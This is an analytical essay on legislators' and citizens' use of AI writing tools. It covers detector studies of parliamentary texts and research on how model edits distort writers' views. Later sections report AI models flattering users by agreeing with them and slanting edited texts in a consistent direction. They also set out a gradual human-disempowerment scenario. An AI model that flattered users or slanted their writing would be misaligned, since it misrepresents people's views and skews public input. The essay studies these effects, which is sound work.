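The strongest point in favor of AI is that it helps people who never had staff. According to Rosenthal and Yoon, each member of the US House of Representatives could employ 18 permanent staff in 2009, while Dane notes that many foreign legislatures have very few. Ordinary people have wanted this kind of help since antiquity. In Athens, Lysias wrote speeches mostly for people involved in criminal cases. These clients knew what had happened but needed someone to put it well, like the bank customer who uses a model to write her complaint.

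Without a chatbot, a legislator who has no staff may stay silent or read a speech from party headquarters rather than spend an afternoon thinking a bill through herself. If she used to read out the party's briefing and now questions a chatbot about the bill until she finds an argument she believes, she is exercising more judgment than before.

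## AI-drafted speeches and motions in parliaments

Parliaments published their members' speeches and writing long before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare texts from before and after its release. In the most detailed study so far, Suvanto and colleagues examined 4,209 written statements from the British Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Riksdag, all from 2021 or later. British ministers use written statements, often drafted by civil servants, to announce or report what the government is doing. The Riksdag rejects most of its members' motions, so a motion may serve mainly to put a position on record.

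### A classifier trained on summaries

For each language, Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 texts from before chatbots were widely used. They had Gemini reduce each text to a short list of points that kept its thesis, supporting arguments and nuances. In a new session, a model received only this list and wrote a full text from it. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the British ones used for training.

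The classifier adds up weights for the words and word pairs in a text:

*s* = α + Σ*wf*,

where *f* is the number of times a word or pair occurs, *w* is its weight and α is a constant. A word's weight starts at (*m* − *h*)/(*m* + *h*), where *m* and *h* are its counts in the model texts and the human texts. A word that occurs 30 times in model texts and 10 times in human ones therefore starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to correct the classifier's mistakes. It flags a text as model-written if *s* is zero or more.

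One model-written paragraph about Britain's role in international discussions scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which is more common in the human texts, lowered the score to 8.8. Also replacing several other words lowered it to 2.9, which was still high enough to be flagged. So an aide who changes a few words in a chatbot's draft may not hide where it came from.

Suvanto and colleagues classified each text as a whole, then classified its paragraphs separately. In the paragraph analysis, they counted only paragraphs of at least 30 words with scores well away from zero. The table gives the percentage of texts flagged by each method. The British figures are for calendar years, and the Swedish ones are for parliamentary sessions, which begin in the autumn.

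| Britain / Sweden | British, any paragraph | British, whole text | Swedish, any paragraph | Swedish, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 / – | 2.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 2022 / 2021–22 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 2023 / 2022–23 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 2024 / 2023–24 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 2025 / 2024–25 | 8.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| 2026 (to April) / 2025–26 | 15.5% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 6.5% |

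The earliest figures show how often the classifier flags human writing by mistake. The British paragraph rate rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so something else must have caused nearly all of that increase. If the classifier still wrongly flags 3.5% of human statements, models contributed to about 12% of the 2026 statements ((15.5 − 3.5)/(100 − 3.5) = 12.4%). The same correction lowers the latest Swedish figure from 9.4% to 8.5%.

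Even after this correction, the British rate rose steeply in 2026. Some of that rise may come from the training data, because the researchers generated all of it with recent models. The classifier may recognize text from those models more easily than text from the chatbots that people used in 2023.

### Flagged paragraphs and flagged texts

In the latest British data, whole-text flags are about a seventh as common as paragraph flags, compared with more than two-thirds as common in Sweden. The British pattern suggests that people usually wrote most of a statement and used a model to add or rewrite a paragraph or two. Swedish members seem more likely to have a model produce most of a motion.

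This comparison is rough. Human paragraphs lower a whole text's score, so a long statement can contain several model-written paragraphs and still pass as human. Suvanto and colleagues measured how rarely their whole-text method flags human writing, but not how often it misses a text written entirely by a model. They also warn that differences between the languages make the two countries' results hard to compare.

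The share of a text written by a model also doesn't show who supplied the argument. A single flagged paragraph might contain a statement's only justification for a policy, while a fully flagged motion might follow its author's notes point by point. If a member lists five reasons to fund rural buses and has a chatbot turn them into a motion, the position and the reasons are hers. The classifier should still flag the motion, because the researchers created their training data in almost exactly the same way. It would probably also flag a motion by a colleague who typed only "write a motion about rural buses". The researchers didn't test whether it could distinguish the two.

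A Swedish motion contains a formal proposal, often a single sentence, followed by the reasons for it. Many proposals are probably too short to count in the paragraph analysis, so most of the flagged paragraphs presumably contain reasons. A member could have chosen the proposal and had a model write the reasons for it.

*MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, a statement from Chalmers University of Technology, where the lead researcher works, reports that around 300 motions in the last session contained some AI-assisted text, with no significant differences between parties. If members were letting models choose their positions, motions flagged as AI-assisted might be more similar across rival parties in what they propose than unflagged ones. Researchers could test this with the same data.

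### One word in ten

Suvanto and colleagues excluded speeches because transcripts contain traces of spontaneous talk, which are hard for models to imitate. In September 2026, The Economist ran Pangram's detector on speeches of more than 100 words from several parliaments. *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian reprint of the article, gives as the main result that about one word in ten in British parliamentary debates was composed with the help of AI. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) instead describes those words as "AI generated".

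Pangram's result fits both descriptions, because Pangram usually labels a text "AI" even when a model wrote it from a person's notes, as the tests on peer reviews showed. It would probably do the same with a speech that ChatGPT wrote from an MP's own notes.

Use seems to be higher in Canada. According to paNOW's *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said there in late 2025. Canadian journalist Dale Smith's *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (2026), which uses "digital asbestos" to mean AI, adds that Australia matched Canada's rate and that the House of Lords had a higher rate than the House of Commons. *Нейрорусофобия и ИИмпичмент* (2026), from the Russian state-funded outlet Life.ru, instead puts Canada and Australia at about three times the British rate. That ratio doesn't fit the other figures unless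 they cover different periods.

Smith suspects that the Canadian figure is too high, partly because members make so many formulaic speeches. Party leaders' offices supply talking points, and backbenchers can get speeches on some bills from civil servants. This could affect the figure even if Pangram makes no mistakes. If one person in a leader's office has a chatbot write a script and 20 members read it out, Pangram will flag 20 speeches, although only one person decided to use AI.

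Evidence from the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, makes it less likely that formulaic speech explains most of the flags. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, tested 300 extracts from Senedd proceedings after ChatGPT's release and paired each with an older extract of similar length from the same type of business. Pangram flagged none of the older extracts, which would be unlikely if it mislabeled more than about 1% of such text. It flagged 43 of the newer ones as fully or partly AI-generated. The share of newer extracts flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election.

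The election changed who was speaking, so the last increase may come from new members rather than a change of habit. Allen also warns that he didn't choose the extracts to represent all debates, and Pangram can't analyze speeches in Welsh. He found flagged text in all the major parties and in ministers' prepared responses. But he points out that before ChatGPT, many members were "just reading out what a busy researcher had printed off". For those members, a chatbot may have replaced the researcher's judgment without changing their own contribution.

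In August 2026, the German newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung reported on a study of AI use in Bundestag speeches in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Berlin*. The article opens with the question of whether algorithms will soon write Germany's laws, a much larger claim than that they write speeches.

In the US Congress, words that models overuse, such as "unwavering", have become more common mainly in the House of Representatives. They are especially common in one-minute speeches and in written remarks that members add to the record, often to honor a retiree, a firefighter or a local artist. When they appear in speeches about policy, the bill tends to be uncontroversial and would have passed anyway. Someone still has to tell the model what the firefighter did, and a member gives up little judgment by letting it word the praise. Word counts can miss a lot of AI-written text, though. These words became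 less common in 2025, probably because newer models use them less.

### What members say they use it for

The Canadian MPs whom paNOW quotes mostly describe AI as a research tool. Luc Berthold, a Conservative, uses it for research and said he will probably use a sentence if it is "really good", but that AI usually can't express things the way he wants to. His colleague Scott Reid used it during question period to find out which rule a heckler was breaking, so he could report the interruption to the clerk.

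Ben Carr, a Liberal who doesn't use AI himself, thinks it would be "somewhat problematic" to generate an entire speech but sees nothing wrong with using AI to collect your thoughts. He said that a member can still represent a community while using it "to generate your thoughts and your views and your perspectives". He may have meant only that a chatbot can help members organize what they already think. If he meant this literally, however, he would object to members using AI to write up their own arguments but not to using it to supply the arguments.

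Life.ru reports that the British MP Steve Yemm told The Economist that his office uses AI, including for speeches. Pangram had classed one of his June speeches as entirely AI-written. His answer doesn't show whether he gave the AI a position, a list of reasons or only a topic. Another MP denied using AI, but said that he and his assistant joke about how often his style resembles AI writing. Allen, who quotes the denial, found it unconvincing.

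In November 2026, the public saw part of a prompt after a fellow train passenger photographed an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT before Burnham spoke at the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked how to make the speech "a little more emotive", according to *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026). Downing Street replied that the aide was seeking feedback on a draft "that had already been written", according to *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (New Vision, 2026).

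The prompt supports this account, because asking for more emotion implies that a text already exists. The prompt doesn't show who wrote that text, and EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) notes that the government didn't say. The government did say that nobody used ChatGPT's suggestions. If that's true, the speech contains no trace of the exchange, and nobody outside the office would have known about it without the photograph.

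### Votes, amendments and answers

Researchers don't yet seem to have compared how members with flagged and unflagged speeches vote, amend bills or answer questions. Votes would be the easiest to compare but would reveal little, because in most parliaments members usually vote with their party. Free votes, on which parties give no instructions, and amendments that members draft themselves would be better tests.

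Debates may offer the best evidence. In the House of Commons, a member giving a speech can let a colleague interrupt with a question, and the official record prints both the question and the reply. The reply is usually unscripted, so it shows whether the member can defend the argument beyond the prepared text. Researchers could collect the same member's replies from speeches flagged as AI-written and from unflagged ones, then ask graders who don't know which is which whether each reply adds a reason or a fact. If the member uses AI only for wording, the two sets should be equally good.

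Members choose when to give way, and one who doesn't understand his script may refuse, so researchers would have to count refusals too. For comparison, they would also need members' replies during speeches that party staff wrote. Smith wants Canada to ban prepared speeches and return to a 1956 Speaker's ruling that allowed them only in limited cases, which would force members to show in every debate how well they know their case.

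### Ministers who ask and then write for themselves

Some of the most consequential uses of chatbots in government produce no AI-written text to detect. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said in August 2025 that he often consulted AI services for a second opinion, for example by asking what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. If he then explained a policy in his own words, a detector would correctly label the text as human-written.

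His example may describe good judgment, because a leader who asks for the case against his own plan could be weighing it more carefully. But if he asked what to do and accepted the answer, he would be delegating his judgment. The public would need to see the conversation to know which had happened, which is occasionally possible. In 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom-of-information law to obtain ChatGPT records belonging to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

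The question about small businesses matters more, because a minister's beliefs about causes affect which policies he considers. Kyle's department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials. The prompts can't confirm this, since they don't show what he read afterward or whether an answer changed his mind. But they come much closer to showing delegated judgment than his speeches could.

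### What declarations would reveal

Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure of AI use in the texts they examined. They searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and read every match. No binding rule required members to disclose AI use, though the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of parliaments, recommends labeling AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version.

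That recommendation would help researchers, because labels that named the version would let them check whether members' arguments changed when a chatbot did. But a label such as "AI-assisted" would cover both a corrected comma and an argument the member never considered. According to Chalmers University of Technology, the European Union's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026, are meant to separate such cases by exempting AI used solely for editing. The exemption gives authors a reason to describe their use of AI as editing, even when a model has changed what they claimed.

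Allen proposes that each member of the Senedd publish a statement, updated every few months, on how their office uses AI. An office could say that it doesn't use AI, uses it for research but not for speeches, uses it as an editor, or uses it for everything. The statements would reveal some AI use that a detector can't, because a minister who consults a chatbot and then writes his own speech would have to declare research use. Researchers could also compare the statements with detector results. If Pangram often flagged speeches from an office that claimed to use AI only for research, the statement might be wrong, or the speeches might have come from party headquarters.

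The statements would still describe an office's habits rather than any particular speech. "Research" could mean finding a rule, as Reid did, or asking which side of a bill to support. Members would reveal more by declaring whether AI had suggested the position or the main arguments, and who had checked them. They might not answer candidly, and some wouldn't know what their staff had done. A parliament might learn more from an anonymous survey of members and their staff than from signed statements, since some ICML reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey that they had broken the conference's ban on AI.

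## From delegated writing to loss of human influence

Handing a judgment to a model doesn't by itself reduce anyone's influence. If a legislator lets a chatbot choose her argument and it picks the one she would have picked, she has saved time and the legislature hears the same case. Several more things have to happen before delegated writing leads to disempowerment. The table lists them for an imaginary public consultation on the advocacy office.

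| Step | In the consultation |
|---|---|
| The model's choice differs from the person's | A resident wants the office but with a smaller budget, and a chatbot drafts a comment opposing it on grounds of cost |
| The person doesn't correct it | She skims the draft and sends it |
| Many people move the same way | Hundreds of other residents send comments that overstate their worries about cost |
| An institution acts on the result | A committee counts the comments and drops the plan |
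| The change is hard to reverse | Later committees rely on AI summaries of AI-drafted comments, and nobody on the staff still knows how to find out what residents want |

Experiments show that models alter the opinions people express and that people often keep the changes. Some evidence suggests that the changes run in one direction and that institutions act on this kind of text. The claim that people couldn't reverse the result is supported mostly by argument.

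### Changes that writers leave in

The best evidence on whether people correct what a model writes for them comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly.

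About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did. The average distortion across all the qualities rated on this scale was about half as large when the model worked from a full paragraph as when it had only the agreement rating.

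Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. But in a follow-up study, warning people that AI tends to do this didn't make them edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Software that picked the least distorting of several drafts cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to use such software.

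Someone commenting on a plan for her own street has more at stake than the participants did, and might read a draft more carefully. Making everyone sound more extreme also pushes the two sides apart, but doesn't necessarily help either one.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in ordinary use. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In one of their examples, a woman understands what a forest is worth and wants to protect it from a development that would clear it, but she is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the comment misstates her position, her action no longer expresses her values, even though her beliefs and values haven't changed.

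The researchers had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to disempower the user in each of these ways. Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as letting Claude script a series of personal messages. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software.

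A conversation can have the potential to disempower someone without harming them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she knows about her illness, but disempowers her only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interests. Someone who has Claude write a whole breakup message may agree with every word, and a researcher who sees only the conversation can't tell whether they do.

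Rating errors also matter more when the outcome is rare. If Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe for distorted actions, these errors would account for about 60% of the 1-in-6,000 figure.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". Signs of actions that went against the user's values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. The true rate could be higher, because people may not return to the same conversation to complain, and those who never notice that a message misstated their views won't express regret.

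Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, though it stayed below 10%. A shift toward riskier topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. But the increase may reflect users becoming more willing to discuss personal crises, or different people leaving ratings.

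Better models could also have raised the share by giving people fewer ordinary errors to report. For example, if 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about simple mistakes, halving the complaints raises the worrying share from 5% to 6.25%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

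Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People are unlikely to correct a model when they are pleased with what it tells them, and a company that trains its models to earn good ratings may encourage the behavior.

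This evidence is mainly about private life, and it doesn't show many people moving in the same direction. The most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs was by agreeing with what the user already thought. A model that flatters everyone pushes people further in the different directions they already leaned.

### How small edits could move a debate

Public debate could shift even if no author delegates any judgment. If a model made every text it polished slightly more favorable to one side, each author might still recognize her own view in the result and approve it. Together, though, the published texts would favor that side more than the drafts did.

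Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found edits of this kind. They asked nine models to edit short posts and arguments on 13 contested topics while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Even when edited posts stayed on the author's side, the models tended to shift opinions in a consistent direction. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts toward the "in favor" side on every topic from Twitter except atheism. Models from different companies had broadly similar biases.

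The scores come from embeddings, so a change of style may have affected them. But when the researchers told the models to take an ideological viewpoint, the scores moved as expected. For example, the bias in favor of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as the viewpoint became more conservative.

Models also favor the same side when they are given only a question. In *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), five models answered questions from old *New York Times* debates. The models supported the proposition in 56% of their essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for the human contributors. The models' reasons were also more similar, and only 3% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65% of the human ones.

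As an illustration, suppose 10,000 residents comment on the advocacy office, 4,900 in favor and 5,100 against. Their comments range from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor), with 100 comments at each point near the middle. A model polishes 60% of the comments and shifts each polished comment 3 points toward support. Of the 300 opposing comments within 3 points of the middle, the 180 that were polished now read as being in favor. The committee therefore counts 5,080 comments in favor and 4,920 against.

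The direction of the edits matters more than their size. No comment moved more than 3 points, and the 180 residents whose comments changed sides had been nearly undecided. If the model had instead moved half of the polished comments up and half down, about 90 would have crossed in each direction and the opponents would have kept their majority.

The shift could grow if residents also read one another's comments. Someone who reads slightly more favorable comments may become slightly more favorable herself, and the model then edits whatever she writes next. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this process. In a simple case where everyone uses the model and is equally stubborn, the average opinion eventually shifts by an amount *s* that satisfies

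*s* = (1 − λ)(*B* + *ms*).

Here λ is the weight people give to their original opinion, *B* is the average shift from one round of editing, and *m* is the fraction of any difference in opinion that survives an edit. The term *B* + *ms* is how far the comments people read have moved, and 1 − λ is how much weight people give those comments. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (1 − λ)*B* / [1 − (1 − λ)*m*].

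The next table continues the illustration with *B* = 3 points and *m* = 0.9.

| Weight on original opinion (λ) | Long-run shift | Compared with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.2 points | 4.7 times |
| 0.3 | 5.7 points | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.9 points | 0.6 times |

Whether small edits grow or fade depends on how stubborn people are. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% using the model, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of editing. But the opinions were artificial, and real people also learn from events, friends and news that no model has edited.

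Röttger and colleagues provide some evidence that readers respond to AI's changes. AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant when it had changed this only a little. Very small edits may therefore persuade nobody, though they could still change a committee's count.

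### Institutions that act on what people write

American regulators have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules, so researchers can check whether the comments affect the final rules. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years and used language models to match the claims in them to parts of the final rules. Agencies directly adopted wording from 11% of the comments matched to provisions they revised and 26% of those matched to provisions they added. These percentages leave out comments on provisions that never changed, so they don't show how likely a typical comment is to change a rule.

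Spangher and colleagues also asked models how proposed rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points in the real comments. Most models agreed most often with commenters from government and industry, and least often with labor unions. If people let models choose what to say, regulators might hear more of what governments and companies already think. But the models in this test weren't given any commenter's own complaint. A nurse who tells a chatbot how a rule would disrupt her night shifts should get a different comment.

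A California case shows how hard it is to establish that AI-written comments changed a decision. In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution authority voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The authority usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, but opponents of these rules had sent more than 20,000 through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, agency insiders said the messages almost certainly influenced the vote.

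It isn't clear, however, whether the AI wrote the messages or only varied the wording of a form letter. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. When the authority contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. If many of the others also knew nothing about them, the main problem was impersonation, because people can't delegate a judgment on a message they never knew about. Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate.

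### Whether people could reverse the change

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. The California vote falls far short of this because the board could take up the rules again.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe a bias that a company could easily remove. They tested the instructions behind a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains other people's posts. Grok supported posts opposing abortion more often than posts defending abortion rights. The researchers traced this to a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives". When they deleted that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

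Dependence may be harder to undo than a biased instruction. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that only gives advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A company might show before release that no single answer could do much harm, but that result holds only if users keep checking the answers, and someone who checks every draft at first may stop within a year.

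Institutions can become dependent too. Suppose a legislature closes its research office because members prefer chatbots. If the chatbots later prove unreliable, the legislature can restore the budget in a day but may need years to rebuild the expertise. Competition could also discourage people from returning to unaided work. Sharma and colleagues think people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams outcompete people working alone but produce work that departs from their human members' values, anyone who leaves a team to avoid this problem may fall behind. Individual disempowerment could in this way lead to the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, but none of the studies of AI writing described here has followed an institution through that process.

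### Deference, lost skills and a wider hearing

Sharma and colleagues point out that relying on a model isn't disempowering in itself. People who can no longer navigate by the stars haven't lost control over where they go, because they have GPS. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to defer to others. By this standard, a resident who can no longer write a formal letter, but with a model's help sends one that expresses exactly what she means, hasn't lost anything important.

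That standard applies to one person in one situation, and a skill can matter more to a society than to any individual in it. A resident may never need to write a letter without help, but a legislature needs some people who can work out what a bill would do without asking the AI system they are checking.

Help with writing can also give people influence they didn't have. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer AI tools that explain draft rules and help people put their views in a form officials would pay attention to. This is only a proposal, but Röttger and colleagues' results suggest there is demand for such help. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time. In just over half of those cases, one reason was that it better reflected their opinion.

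AI also raised apparent confidence by 18 points for people whose own paragraphs had sounded unusually hesitant, but by under 3 points for those who already sounded sure of themselves. With AI help, a resident who would otherwise have stayed silent is heard, even if the model moves her comment 3 points from what she meant. But if thousands of new commenters use the same model, their comments could add to a shift that none of them wanted.

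### Objections to the gradual scenario

Some critics accept that people will delegate a great deal to AI but doubt that this would lead to gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence but neglect feedback that would slow it. In their scenario, people mostly watch as they lose control of institutions. In the past, people who lost out to new technology organized against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

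His alternative isn't necessarily safer, since he thinks AI could cause serious social conflict. He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But if he is right, nobody can forecast disempowerment just by extending today's trends in AI use.

Another objection is that influence lost by many people may pass to a few others instead of disappearing. The guideline that biased Grok's explanations came from X, so X gained influence over how people understood one another's posts. A small group that controls the most widely used models could gain much more. This would still be bad for everyone else, but it is a different danger from humans losing influence altogether, because the people in control could change course.

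A slow process also gives people time to respond, if they notice it. Textile workers knew they were losing work to the looms. A resident whose comment comes back from the model 3 points more favorable to the office probably won't notice, and the committee that counts the comments has no earlier drafts to compare them with. Before people could oppose that kind of change, someone would have to compare what residents wrote with what the model returned.
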